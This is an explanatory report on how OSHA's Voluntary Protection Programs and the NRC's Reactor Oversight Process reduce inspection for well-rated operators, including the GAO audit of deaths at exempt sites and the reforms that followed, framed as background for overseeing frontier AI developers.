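# Earned regulatory relief: how OSHA and the NRC inspect highly rated operators less, and whether frontier AI could be overseen the same way

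## What it means to earn lighter inspection

Earned regulatory relief, or earned relief for short, is a reduction in a regulator's scrutiny of an operator because of the operator's own rating or record. The operator might be a chemical plant, a warehouse or the owner of a nuclear reactor. The regulator judges from the operator's performance that it needs less watching than others, and sends inspectors less often or for fewer hours. If the operator's performance slips, it should lose the relief.

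Two US agencies have run schemes like this for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, began its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, has used its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) since 2000. Their experience bears on whether governments could similarly oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

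### The two agencies

OSHA sets and enforces workplace safety and health standards across most of the economy, from building sites and foundries to offices. States may run their own programmes if these are at least as effective as the federal one. According to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, state programmes cover more than 40 per cent of US workers.

There are very few workplace safety inspectors. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* reports that the labour federation AFL-CIO's annual count for 2026 was 1,651 inspectors (618 federal and 1,033 state) for 12 million workplaces, or one for about every 7,000. The federation also calculated that inspectors could reach each workplace once every 191 years, according to the Kalmanovitz Initiative's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

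The AFL-CIO campaigns for more inspectors, so its estimate is worth checking against OSHA's own counts. In fiscal 2025, federal inspectors made 30,283 inspections and state inspectors made 38,335. At that rate, inspecting 12 million workplaces once each would take about 175 years, which is close to the AFL-CIO's figure. But the rate varies widely by industry. Just over half of the federal inspections were in construction, so a roofing contractor has a fair chance of being inspected, while an insurance office has almost none. Capacity is also shrinking. OSHA planned 20,855 federal inspections for fiscal 2026, nearly a third fewer than it made in 2025, and 22,040 for fiscal 2027.

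The NRC, by contrast, has 95 commercial reactors in the ROP, according to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the agency's annual performance letters for 2025. That count includes Palisades in Michigan, which had regained operational status but not yet restarted. The agency stations two resident inspectors at every operating plant, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, and teams from its regional offices also visit. Even a reactor with the top rating gets thousands of hours of inspection.

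Before OSHA admits a site to the VPP, three to five people spend about four days reviewing it on site, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. That comes to perhaps 100 to 160 working hours, and a site that passes may not have another full review for several years.

### Kinds of inspection

OSHA sorts its inspections by what prompts them. A programmed inspection is a routine visit to a site that OSHA chose in advance under a targeting plan. An archived OSHA inspection manual requires the selection to rest on "objective or neutral" criteria, so an area office cannot pick an employer because it dislikes them. An unprogrammed inspection follows a death, a serious injury, a complaint or a referral (such as a tip from another agency).

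OSHA gives priority to unprogrammed work. In fiscal 2025 it responded to 30,887 complaints, some with a visit and some with an inquiry from the office. It also inspected after 3,444 reports of severe injury and dealt with another 9,334 through "rapid response investigations", which do not count as inspections. The agency expects that with fewer staff the unprogrammed share may grow. As programmed inspections become rarer, an exemption from them is worth less to an employer.

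The NRC decides how much to inspect a reactor based on its performance. However good its record, every operating reactor gets a minimum programme called baseline inspection. The NRC adds supplemental inspection when a reactor's performance falls. Nuclear Engineering International reported that for 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category and received only baseline inspection. The other five were in the second category, each with one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve, and faced supplemental inspection. None was in the three lower categories, the last of which requires a reactor to shut down.

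Baseline inspection therefore resembles OSHA's programmed inspection in being routine, with the large difference that no reactor can earn its way out of it.

### Three forms of relief

OSHA exempts worksites in the VPP from routine, or "programmed," inspections. An employer applies for a particular worksite and must show that the site has low injury rates for its industry and a strong safety management system, which OSHA now judges against seven core elements under its *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026). As GAO noted, OSHA can still inspect an approved site after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Smaller firms have their own program, the Safety and Health Achievement Recognition Program (SHARP). Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, a SHARP firm first goes through a full consultation visit, including a survey of all its hazards, and is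 then exempt from programmed inspections for as long as its certificate lasts.

Under the ROP, unlike the VPP, a reactor's owner does not apply for anything. The NRC rates every reactor, uses a table called the action matrix to convert the results into a level of response, and increases scrutiny as performance falls. "Relief" is a slightly generous word for this, since a well-run reactor gets the standard amount of inspection and a badly run one gets more. Owners have much the same incentive under either program, because a clean record means fewer inspectors. The difference matters to the public when the regulator gets a rating wrong, because a worksite that OSHA has wrongly admitted to the VPP loses its routine inspections altogether, while a reactor that the NRC has wrongly placed in the top category still has two inspectors on the premises.

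A fleet-wide reduction cuts inspection for every operator because of the industry's overall record. The NRC adopted one in March 2026, as part of a package that lowers baseline hours by 38 per cent. It cited improved industry performance, advances in technology, and directions from Congress and the president. Under the definition above this is relief, but no single operator has earned it. A plant with a mediocre record gets the same shorter baseline programme as the best plant in the country. It cannot lose that reduction through its own conduct, although the NRC may add supplemental inspections.

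### What earned relief is not

A lighter inspection schedule doesn't change the operator's legal duties. A VPP site must meet the same OSHA standards as its competitors, and OSHA can cite the employer for violations an inspector finds after an accident. The NRC said that under its 2026 changes, plant owners remain responsible for safety and must correct all non-compliances.

Regulators sometimes offer leniency of that second kind, which can be mistaken for earned relief. In its plans for fiscal 2027, OSHA proposed limiting its use of employers' own safety audits in enforcement and reducing penalties for employers acting in good faith. Those measures change what happens after a violation comes to light, whereas earned relief changes how likely the regulator is to find one.

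Targeting by industry hazard is different again. In August 2026 OSHA extended for five years an emphasis programme that directs inspections at common dangers in warehouses and distribution centres (*OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). A warehouse is covered because of the business it is in. Emphasis programmes for four common serious hazards, including falls and electrocution, accounted for 35 per cent of federal inspections in fiscal 2025.

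Some targeting uses a site's own history. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2023) sets out a plan for inspecting workplaces outside construction, based on the injury records employers file. A site with few injuries is less likely to be inspected under such a plan, which somewhat resembles earned relief. But the site gets no rating and no promise of fewer inspections, and OSHA has never examined how it manages safety.

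An accounting office with eight employees that has never seen an OSHA inspector has not earned lighter inspection. It is exempt because of its size and its industry's injury rate. Every year Congress attaches a condition, known as a rider, to OSHA's funding. According to OSHA's guidance on the rider, an employer is exempt from programmed safety inspections if it has had no more than ten employees at any time in the past 12 months and its industry's DART rate is below the national average. The DART rate is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year that cause days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer. OSHA can still act in some cases, including complaints, imminent dangers, health hazards and fatal accidents.

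That test does not depend on how the office behaves. The office could keep its exemption after a run of injuries, but could lose it by hiring three more people, even after a spotless decade. A SHARP firm of the same size had to let a consultant examine the whole workplace before receiving its exemption.

The rider also restricts OSHA in a way that earned relief does not. If OSHA has doubts about a VPP site, it can review the site and end its participation, but it has to find an exception to the rider before it can act on doubts about a tiny employer in a low-hazard industry. In September 2026 the Labor Department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, warned OSHA that it might have made nearly 500 inspections over 14 months that the rider forbids. *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that OSHA did a preliminary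 review of 27 of the files and found four inspections that met none of the exceptions. Officials attributed the other 23 to coding errors.

Finally, under earned relief the government still writes the rules and checks compliance, whereas under self-regulation an operator or its trade association does both. Industry employees do take some part in the checking. OSHA trains employees of existing VPP sites, whom GAO described as volunteers, to carry out parts of its reviews at other sites as Special Government Employees. The head of OSHA makes the final decision to admit a site.

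### The bargain

The case for lighter inspection is that it offers both sides a trade. The regulator has too few inspectors and wants to send them where the danger is, and operators want fewer visits. So the regulator offers fewer visits to operators that can show they are safe, which frees inspectors for other operators and gives all of them a reason to improve.

How much inspector time the trade frees depends on how often the sites would otherwise be inspected. GAO counted 2,174 VPP sites in 2008, out of roughly 8.6 million worksites nationwide. At the recent average pace of one inspection per workplace every 175 years, OSHA would have inspected only about a dozen of those sites a year anyway. The true figure must be higher, because many VPP sites are in industries that OSHA targets (chemicals was the largest group). But OSHA also has to review each site before admitting it, and then review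 Star sites, those at the highest level of the VPP, every three to five years. With some 2,000 sites, that could mean several hundred reviews a year, each occupying a small team for days. It is quite possible that the VPP uses more staff time than it saves, in which case the argument for it has to rest on the improvement it encourages. The NRC, by contrast, spends thousands of hours on each reactor, so a modest cut across the fleet frees a lot of inspectors' time.

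Inspecting highly rated operators less works only under three conditions. The first is that the rating tracks the danger. If it mostly reflects good paperwork, or if it counts sprained ankles at a plant whose real hazard is an explosion, the regulator will withdraw inspectors from the wrong places. Ratings also tend to rely on figures that operators supply, and these can be poor. An Inspector General audit found that between 2016 and 2020 an average of 59 per cent of establishments failed to file the yearly injury reports that OSHA required, Occupational Health & Safety reported, and OSHA could not tell which establishments had to file. VPP sites report to OSHA separately, so that gap does not directly apply to them, but it shows how little a regulator may know about the workplaces against which it compares its best ones.

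Earned relief also depends on regulators actually downgrading operators, which means removing a favourable rating and the relief that came with it. GAO noted that OSHA's own policy requires it to ask a site to withdraw once the site no longer meets the requirements. But an official then has to take a distinction away from an employer that the agency has publicly held up as a model. If officials rarely do this, operators have little to fear from letting standards slide, and the relief is no longer conditional in practice.

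Regulators have to keep some minimum of scrutiny for every operator, because a rating is based on past performance, and managers leave, owners cut budgets and equipment ages. The NRC's minimum is the baseline programme and the resident inspectors. OSHA's is much thinner, consisting of an annual report from each VPP site, a review every few years, and unprogrammed inspections. Downgrades also depend on this minimum, since a regulator that has stopped visiting will learn of a decline from the operator's own figures, a worker's complaint or an accident.

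## How OSHA exempts its top-rated sites from routine inspection

OSHA announced the VPP on 2 July 1982 to recognise employers that had built thorough safety systems, and had admitted 11 sites by the end of the year. Growth was slow until the mid-1990s. According to OSHA's *Current VPP Statistics* (2019), federal OSHA had 542 sites in the programme in 2000, 1,720 in 2010 and 1,398 in June 2019. State programmes added several hundred more. *Growth in VPP tails off*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, put the combined peak at 2,436 sites in 2010 and linked the decline to labour unions, which disliked the exemption from inspection and had influence over OSHA's leadership at the time.

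Recent figures are scarce. OSHA's *Current Federal and State-Plan Sites in the VPP* (2019) counts 2,130 sites in July 2019, 732 of them under state programmes. The state figure had grown to about 760 by October 2020, including 151 in North Carolina, according to OSHA's *Current VPP Statistics* (2020). If the total is still around 2,100, roughly one US workplace in 5,700 is in the VPP.

The current rules are in a manual that took effect on 16 June 2026. Every state that runs its own plan for private employers also has a VPP, but states need not adopt the new manual.

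### Applying

An employer normally applies for a single worksite. In 2009 OSHA added a route for mobile workforces, such as specialty contractors whose crews move between sites that other companies control. Approval under this route covers the employer's work within a defined area, which can be as large as an OSHA region. OSHA also introduced a corporate route in 2009 but is rewriting it.

OSHA looks at the site's history first. It rejects a site that has had a work-related death of an employee in the past five years or of a contractor's employee in the past year. It also rejects a site that has an open investigation or has had a "willful" violation (one committed knowingly or with plain indifference to the law) in the past five years. Any union at the site must sign the application or state that it doesn't object. A union can withdraw its support at any time, which disqualifies the site.

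Applications wait in a queue, and the regional office returns any it has not reviewed after nine months. Once OSHA has scheduled a visit, the local office takes the site off its programmed inspection lists, up to 75 days before the visit. So the relief can begin before OSHA has evaluated the site.

### The seven elements

Each site must run a safety and health management system with seven elements, which come from guidance OSHA issued to all employers in 2016. The 2026 manual made these elements the framework for the VPP. The association of VPP participants supported the change, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026).

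| Element | Examples of what a site must do |
|---|---|
| Management leadership | Budget for safety, and appraise managers and supervisors on it every year |
| Worker participation | Involve each worker in at least three ways, such as accident investigations or hazard analyses |
| Hazard identification and assessment | Inspect itself monthly, cover the whole site each quarter, and investigate reported near misses |
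| Hazard prevention and control | Eliminate a hazard where possible, and otherwise shield workers from it |
| Education and training | Teach workers about the hazards they face, and managers about the laws against retaliation |
| Program evaluation and improvement | Show progress on at least four of eight "leading indicators", such as how fast managers respond to reports of hazards |
| Communication and coordination with contractors and staffing agencies | Give contractors' workers protection as good as its own employees get |

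Most of these requirements concern how a site manages safety. OSHA leaves each site to identify its own hazards and decide how to control them, so the same seven elements can apply to a refinery and a warehouse. All seven must have been working for at least a year before OSHA will approve a site at the top level, Star.

### The injury rates

A Star site must also have injury rates below the average for its industry. There are two of these. The total case incidence rate (TCIR) counts all recordable injuries and illnesses, and the DART rate counts only the more serious ones. Neither includes deaths, which OSHA handles separately. The formula is the same for both:

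rate = (cases ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

A hundred employees work 200,000 hours in a year of 50 40-hour weeks, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers a year. OSHA adds up the cases and the hours over three years before dividing, and rounds the result to one decimal place.

If a site's 500 full-time workers work 3,000,000 hours over three years and have 36 recordable cases, its TCIR is 2.4. OSHA requires the site to beat the industry average for only one of the three most recent years that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published. If the average was 2.6 in one year and 2.2 in the other two, the site passes, even though its rate is 9 per cent above the average for those two years. The rule is most generous when an industry is getting safer, because the oldest of the three averages is then the easiest to beat.

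But the site has to beat both averages in the same year. Suppose 18 of the 36 cases were serious enough to count towards the DART rate, making it 1.2. If the industry's DART average was 1.1 in the year when its TCIR average was 2.6, and 1.4 in the other two years, the site fails because it beats only one average in each year.

These figures include temporary workers and contractors' employees whom the site supervises directly. The site reports separate rates for other contractors that do a substantial amount of work there, so an injury to one of their workers doesn't change the site's own rate, except in construction, where the site's rate includes all workers.

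One or two accidents can decide the result at a small site, so OSHA allows an alternative calculation. The site first works out what its TCIR would have been with exactly two cases in the latest year. If that figure equals or exceeds the industry average in at least one of the three published years, the site may use the best three of its last four years.

With 50 full-time workers, for example, a site logs 100,000 hours a year, and two cases would give it a rate of 4.0. That is above 2.6, so the site may drop its worst year of the last four. If it had no cases in the first year, then one, four and one, the ordinary calculation, which uses the last three years, gives a rate of 4.0, and the site fails. Dropping the year with four cases gives 1.3, and it passes. With the industry averages used above, this option is open to sites of up to about 90 full-time workers. It protects a small employer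 from one unlucky year, but it also lets the employer discard a year in which the cases reflected a real safety problem.

### The on-site evaluation

If the application is in order, OSHA sends a team to the site. The team needs a leader, a safety specialist and an industrial hygienist (an expert on exposures such as fumes and noise), but the leader can also fill one of the other roles, so the minimum is two people. Sites covered by OSHA's standard for highly hazardous chemicals also get an OSHA auditor trained in process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

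The team reads the site's documents, tours the site and interviews people. It recalculates the injury rates from the site's log and checks the log against accident and first-aid reports, in case the site left something out. It chooses the interviewees itself, speaks to them privately and does not record their names.

It also looks at any bonus scheme linked to injury numbers. OSHA allows these schemes, but a site that gives everyone a prize for a month without injuries must show that the prize does not discourage people from reporting injuries.

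Some members of the team may be Special Government Employees, the volunteers from other VPP companies. OSHA checks them for conflicts of interest and can use them for up to 130 days a year. They can lead a team only when it is reviewing one of OSHA's own offices. At chemical sites they may help with the process safety review, but an OSHA auditor normally must lead it.

Volunteers can do a large share of the work, since a team of one OSHA official and one volunteer would meet the minimum outside the chemical sites. OSHA gets experienced people at little cost. But the volunteers are less independent than government inspectors, because their employers enjoy the same exemption and have an interest in the programme's growth and reputation.

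The team makes a recommendation to OSHA's regional administrator, who then makes one to the head of the agency. The agency head decides on new sites.

### Star, Merit and Demonstration

Star is for sites that meet every requirement, and a site can keep it indefinitely. Merit is for sites with a good safety system that falls short of Star in some respect. Merit sites may have injury rates above the industry average, but they must bring those rates below it within two years and normally have three years in all to reach Star. OSHA aims to visit Merit sites every 12 to 18 months. A Demonstration programme tests an alternative to the usual Star requirements for up to five years. OSHA then either changes the requirements or ends the test sites' participation.

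In practice the VPP is almost entirely a Star programme. The 2019 list had ten Merit sites and two Demonstration sites out of 2,130.

The exemption from programmed inspection applies at every level, so a Merit site can have it while its injury rates are worse than average. The practical risk is small because there are few Merit sites and OSHA visits them often, but exempting such a site departs from the principle that relief goes to operators that have already shown they are safe.

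### What the exemption covers

When OSHA approves a site for the VPP, the local OSHA office takes the site off all its programmed inspection lists for as long as the site stays in the VPP. OSHA reasons that the protection these sites provide "should make programmed inspections unnecessary." A site may decline the exemption and stay on the lists.

Top-rated sites are still subject to unprogrammed inspections, like any other site. OSHA inspects after every work-related death and every "catastrophe", an incident that puts three or more employees in hospital. It also responds to complaints and referrals. Employers must report a death within eight hours and any hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Some of those injury reports also lead to inspections.

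An inspection can also begin because an OSHA officer happens to see a hazard. In one of the manual's examples, an officer notices a contractor's employee on a roof without fall protection and learns on entering that the building is a VPP site. The officer opens one inspection of the contractor and another of the host.

The site therefore avoids only the inspections that nobody there has prompted. Going without them matters most for hazards that have not yet hurt anyone and that workers have not noticed or are afraid to report.

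### Why findings rarely lead to enforcement

The evaluation team goes everywhere an inspector would and may well find violations. But the local office can take enforcement action based on the team's findings only if the site has refused to correct a hazard, the team has recommended action and the head of OSHA has agreed. Otherwise, the site gets up to 90 days to fix the problem, provided it protects workers in the meantime.

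The argument against fining employers for each violation found in a VPP evaluation is that the program depends on candour. Employers volunteer for the evaluation, promise full disclosure and open their records. Fines would deter most of them from volunteering and give the rest good reason to hide their worst problems. To keep evaluation separate from enforcement, OSHA also generally bars an officer who has served on an evaluation team from carrying out an enforcement inspection at the same site for two years.

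Outsiders learn less under this arrangement. Once the site has corrected its hazards, the team leader deletes them from the evaluation report before submitting it for approval, so the public file doesn't show what the team found wrong. If an applicant withdraws, OSHA returns or deletes the whole application. A researcher using the public files would have trouble telling a site that passed easily from one that had a long list of hazards to fix.

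### Staying in the programme

Every site must send OSHA a self-evaluation by 15 February each year, with its injury rates and those of its larger contractors. A regional official reads it and asks for an explanation if the rates have changed a lot. OSHA may ask a site to leave the program if its evaluation is more than 45 days late without good reason.

OSHA returns to a Star site 30 to 42 months after first approving it, then every three to five years. The regional administrator can allow a longer gap when staff are short. A site with a clean record may get a compressed review, in which the team still walks the whole site but concentrates on what has changed since the last visit.

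A site that no longer meets the standard usually gets time to recover. If part of its safety system falls short, OSHA places the site on conditional status, which gives it 90 days to fix that part and requires it to maintain the fix for a year. If its injury rates have risen too high, it gets a two-year plan to reduce them. Chemical sites can get more time. A site with faulty pressure-relief systems, the valves and piping that stop a vessel from bursting, can regain full Star status after about a year with an engineering study and an acceptable repair plan. The repairs may take two years, or in rare cases four, with interim protection for workers.

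A Star site keeps its full exemption from programmed inspection until it leaves the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). OSHA cannot move it down to Merit and has no intermediate stage with more inspection.

If a failing site refuses to withdraw, OSHA can terminate its participation, and the site may appeal to the head of the agency. A site that withdraws to avoid termination can reapply one year after any enforcement case closes, while one that OSHA terminates over an enforcement matter must wait three years. A work-related death starts a separate process, in which OSHA first makes the site's status inactive while it inspects.

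### Elite and Emeritus

The 2026 manual added two distinctions for long-standing participants. One of them, VPP Elite, is for fixed sites that have been in the programme for at least 15 consecutive years. OSHA returns to these sites every seven or eight years instead of every three to five.

Over the previous five years, the site must have had no work-related employee death, no catastrophe, no serious citation that became final, and no period on conditional status or a rate reduction plan. Its injury rates must have been below the industry average in each of those years, which is much harder than beating the average in one year out of three. It must also answer extra questions in its annual evaluation and support at least one employee as a Special Government Employee. A site that breaks a condition goes back to the normal Star schedule within 30 days and needs another five clean years to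 qualify again.

OSHA says the change is partly meant to save staff time. But Elite sites were already exempt from programmed inspections, so the evaluation was their only remaining routine visit. A site with no complaints or serious injuries could now go eight years without a visit from an OSHA team. Most of the conditions depend on events OSHA learns about or figures the site provides, so OSHA would notice a rise in recorded injuries sooner than a gradual decline in maintenance.

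After at least 25 consecutive years as a Star site, and five years without serious trouble, a site can leave the VPP with the honorary status of VPP Emeritus. It then has no more evaluations, annual reports or other VPP duties, and it must take down its VPP flag. It also loses its exemption from programmed inspections and goes back on any OSHA inspection lists that apply to it.

That may be a good trade for many employers, since routine inspections are so rare, but a chemical plant in an industry that OSHA targets gives up more. Few sites can choose it yet. Federal OSHA had 542 VPP sites at the end of 2000 and 665 two years later, so probably no more than about 600 of its sites could have reached 25 years by 2026. Some of those have since left.

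### The Safety Champions Program

Employers still building a safety system can join OSHA's Safety Champions Program, which replaced OSHA Challenge when the *Safety Champions Program Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Participants work through three steps based on the same seven elements as the VPP. Special Government Employees advise them and judge whether they have completed each step, usually without visiting.

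Participation in the scheme "has no impact on any OSHA enforcement activity", so employers get letters of recognition and the use of a logo but no relief from inspection. That seems right, because OSHA may never see the workplace.

### Policy, not statute

No law requires OSHA to run the VPP. The agency bases the program on a general passage in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that declares Congress's aim of encouraging employers and employees to reduce hazards. The exemption is OSHA policy, so a future head of the agency could narrow it by rewriting the manual. The current head has just rewritten the manual to add Elite and Emeritus.

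Supporters have tried for years to change that. Democrats and Republicans together introduced bills about two years after GAO's critical 2009 report, according to Safety+Health's *Bipartisan legislation seeks to make VPP permanent*. The latest attempt in the U.S. Congress, the *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025* (2025), also has a sponsor from each party, but only Republicans supported it when a House committee approved it in September 2025, Bloomberg Government reported in *Safety Assistance Program, Retirement Oversight Advance in House* (2025). The vote was 19 to 16, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2844 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The committee sent the bill to the full House on 3 March 2026. A Senate bill, *To authorize the Department of Labor's voluntary protection program* (2025), went to committee in April 2025.

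The House bill would put the exemption from programmed inspections into law and require OSHA to spend at least 5 per cent of its funds on the programme. It would also require OSHA to set performance goals and document how its regional offices follow up deaths and serious injuries at VPP sites.

Two other provisions of the bill would change how the evaluations work. Special Government Employees would conduct them under the supervision of OSHA staff, whereas OSHA can now choose whether to use any. Visits also could not lead to citations, with no exception for a site that refuses to correct a hazard, the only case in which OSHA can now use its team's findings to take action.

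## When exempt sites had deaths and kept their status

The House bill's clause on documenting follow-up after deaths comes from a May 2009 GAO audit. The audit examined whether OSHA kept unqualified sites out of the VPP. The auditors read the case files of 184 randomly chosen federal VPP sites. They also asked OSHA for a list of every VPP site where someone had died between January 2003 and August 2008, and read the VPP and inspection files for each. They interviewed officials in all ten OSHA regions.

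### Thirty sites

GAO counted 32 deaths at 30 sites. OSHA's policy at the time required the regional office to review a site's safety system after a death and to consider whether the site should stay in the programme. GAO found no record of either step in the VPP files for any of the 30 sites.

The auditors then pieced together what had happened from the inspection files and from interviews with the regions' VPP managers.

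| Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|
| OSHA put the site on conditional status for a year | 5 |
| The site withdrew | 5 |
| The site stayed in until its next scheduled review | 17 |
| VPP staff had not reviewed the site because OSHA's investigation was still open | 3 |

If a worker died soon after a scheduled review, a Star site could keep its exemption for years before a VPP team came back.

One of the 17 sites that stayed had three separate deaths in the period, and the other 29 sites on the list had one each. At another site, inspectors found ten violations related to a death. Seven were serious, meaning they carried a substantial probability of death or serious harm, and one concerned discrepancies in the site's injury logs. OSHA let the site keep its Star status. The log violation should have worried the VPP staff in particular, because they calculate a site's injury rates from its logs.

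The number of deaths may have been higher. OSHA's national office had to ask the regions for the list, and GAO found one site the regions had left out.

### High rates and wrong rates

Most sites never have a death, so OSHA usually has to judge them by their injury rates. In 2007, 12 per cent of VPP sites had at least one three-year rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another site's rate was 7.5 points above its industry's average and had been above average in each of the previous four years. It was still a Star site.

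A site could have a high rate without breaking the rules if it was following a reduction plan. But the national office did not require the regions to report whether they had imposed such plans, so it could not tell whether a region was supervising a high-rate site or had overlooked it.

The reported rates were also unreliable. For 57 per cent of its sample, or about 105 sites, GAO could compare the rate a site had reported with the rate OSHA's team had recorded on site for the same period. The two disagreed at 35 per cent of those sites. One site had reported a rate of zero when the team found 1.7. GAO did not separate errors that made a site look safer from those that made it look less safe, so the disagreements are evidence of poor data but not necessarily of concealment. But some employees told GAO that managers used the VPP's rate requirements to press workers not to report injuries.

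OSHA's teams were not well placed to catch this. They needed written approval from the national office to look at workers' medical information, and in almost 80 per cent of cases the region had not obtained it before the visit.

### Why sites stayed in

OSHA announced an expansion of the programme in 2003 and gave each region a yearly target for new sites. From fiscal 2003 to 2008 the targets totalled 1,381 sites, and the regions approved 1,108. The VPP as a whole, including state programmes, more than doubled in size. OSHA had no goals for how well sites should perform once admitted.

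GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004) had earlier found promising results in OSHA's voluntary programmes but recommended evaluating them fully before expanding them. According to EHS Today's *GAO Report Praises OSHA's Voluntary Programs* (2004), John Henshaw, then head of OSHA, replied that the Labor Department generally agreed, but he did not say whether expansion would wait for better data. OSHA's own notice about the report emphasised the praise. The agency did commission a survey of VPP sites, but GAO later judged the survey unreliable, and the expansion went ahead in the meantime.

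The regions also had wide discretion. After a death, the regional administrator decided whether to send a VPP team and whether to recommend keeping the site in the program. The VPP manager who handled the follow-up was also responsible for recruiting new sites, and so had good reason to view participants favourably. Removing a site also meant extra work for the manager.

No one at headquarters checked what regions decided after a death, and OSHA's manual did not require regions to record those decisions in the VPP file. Some regional officials had asked for guidance on what to record, but the official in charge of the programme told GAO, wrongly, that the manual already covered it. Two regions also tried shorter reviews that covered only one or two of the four elements then required of a safety system. OSHA reviewed almost 10 per cent of its sites this way between 2000 and 2006, before dropping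 the idea.

Giving regional officials discretion is reasonable because deaths differ so much. But without a deadline, a written reason or anyone at headquarters to read it, an official could leave a site in the VPP by doing nothing. OSHA agreed to improve its documentation and its controls over the regions, but it promised only to keep refining its performance measures.

### The press investigation

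Two years later, the Center for Public Integrity's *Model workplaces not always so safe* (2011) reported a larger total of at least 80 deaths at VPP sites since 2000. Investigators had found serious violations in at least 47 of those cases. One of the sites, a Tropicana plant in Bradenton, Florida, kept its status after an explosion. The article was the first in a series by Chris Hamby, who spent eight months on the subject and went through thousands of pages of documents, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Investigations spotlight workplace safety* (2011).

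Hosier's *80 deaths at VPP sites since 2000* (2011) reported that about 65 per cent of the companies where workers had died had stayed in the programme. ISHN's *Close scrutiny and questions when a VPP site has a fatality* reported that seven workers had died at five Star refineries since mid-2007, and that all five refineries kept their status. In one case, a boiler exploded at a Valero refinery. OSHA cited Valero for a serious violation, and the company paid $4,500 in a settlement without admitting that it had broken the rules. It blamed the companies that had made and installed the boiler. Wisconsin Watch (2011) described a food-packaging company that was still in the VPP after a worker's death and a fine of $127,350.

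Most fines were far smaller. *When Safety Becomes Voluntary* (Common Dreams, 2012) quotes the Center's figures, which show that VPP companies paid about $8,000 on average in death cases where OSHA found a violation. But this is weak evidence of favouritism, because the legal maximum for a single serious violation was then $7,000 for any employer.

The number of deaths was also uncertain. A partner story, Facing South's *Workplace deaths raise questions about OSHA experiment in self-regulation* (2011), put it at 74 or more. OSHA's database was missing at least 15 deaths, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *OSHA acknowledges database of fatal accidents incomplete*. OSHA confirmed that the deaths should have been included but could not explain why they weren't.

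Davis Layne, who ran the association of VPP participants, told Facing South that in his experience the companies in the programme had "a true commitment to workplace safety and health." Other supporters argued that many sites had become safer since joining. Both claims could be true even if the programme kept sites that no longer belonged in it.

### What a death proves

Critics charged that VPP sites are dangerous and, separately, that when a worker died at one, nobody properly decided whether the site still qualified.

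The death counts give no reason to think that VPP sites were unusually deadly. If federal VPP sites were of average size for the programme, GAO's figures imply that they employed around 370,000 people in 2003 and 630,000 in 2008. They had 32 deaths in five years and eight months, or about one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with a national rate of between four and five. The comparison is crude, because the national total includes farms, building sites and road crashes, and because OSHA's list may have been incomplete. It therefore can't show that VPP sites were safer than similar workplaces.

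A single death also says less about a site than it may seem to. Suppose that well-run sites have 2 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, that badly run sites have 8, and that one VPP site in ten is badly run. A badly run site with 400 workers would then have a death about once in 31 years, and a well-run one about once in 125 years. If a worker dies at one of these sites, the chance that it is badly run is

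(0.1 × 8) ÷ (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.31

The death has tripled the probability that the site is a bad one, from 10 per cent to 31 per cent, but the site is still more likely to be good. After three unrelated deaths the probability is about 88 per cent, although it would be lower for a very large site, where more deaths happen by chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why one death should lead to a review rather than automatic expulsion.

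Inspectors' findings after a death are usually more informative than the death itself. A site where OSHA found seven serious violations had hazards that its safety system should have caught. If OSHA finds no violation, the site has a much better case for keeping its exempt status.

GAO took a stricter view. OSHA defined Star sites as ones that "successfully protect employees from fatality, injury, and illness", and GAO concluded that sites that didn't meet this definition had stayed in the programme. Read literally, the definition would exclude any site that had ever had a work-related death or even an injury, which OSHA can't have intended.

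The evidence is much stronger for the charge that nobody decided whether the sites should keep their status. The regions may have had sound reasons for keeping some of the 17 sites, but they didn't record them, and they would also have kept a site until its next routine review if no one had died.

### New rules after the audit

In August 2009 OSHA began issuing policy memos that required regions to file a description of each death, the result of the inspection and a dated record of what the VPP staff did afterwards. In April 2011 it asked six of its own officials to review the programme. That December Jordan Barab, the agency's second-in-command, told the Center for Public Integrity that OSHA was examining "legitimate concerns" from the Center's investigation as part of a "top-to-bottom review".

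*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) Review*, by six officials (Smith, Griffin and colleagues, 2011), surveyed regional VPP managers and evaluation team leaders. Half of the managers and 91 per cent of the team leaders agreed that regions applied VPP policies inconsistently. The review also found that staffing varied widely, with about 23 federal VPP sites for each full-time post in one region and 70 in another.

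The rules on deaths were part of the problem. Smith and colleagues found the manual confusing about whether a VPP team had to visit after a death, and found little guidance on how to expel a site. They recommended that OSHA always thoroughly evaluate a site after a work-related death and suspend it, under a new "inactive" status, until the investigation was over.

The participants' association objected to suspending a company's status, saying that people would assume the company was guilty before anyone had proved it. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, favoured suspension with a chance to regain status later. A union official also supported suspension, and thought a wilful violation should lead to immediate expulsion but a death should not necessarily.

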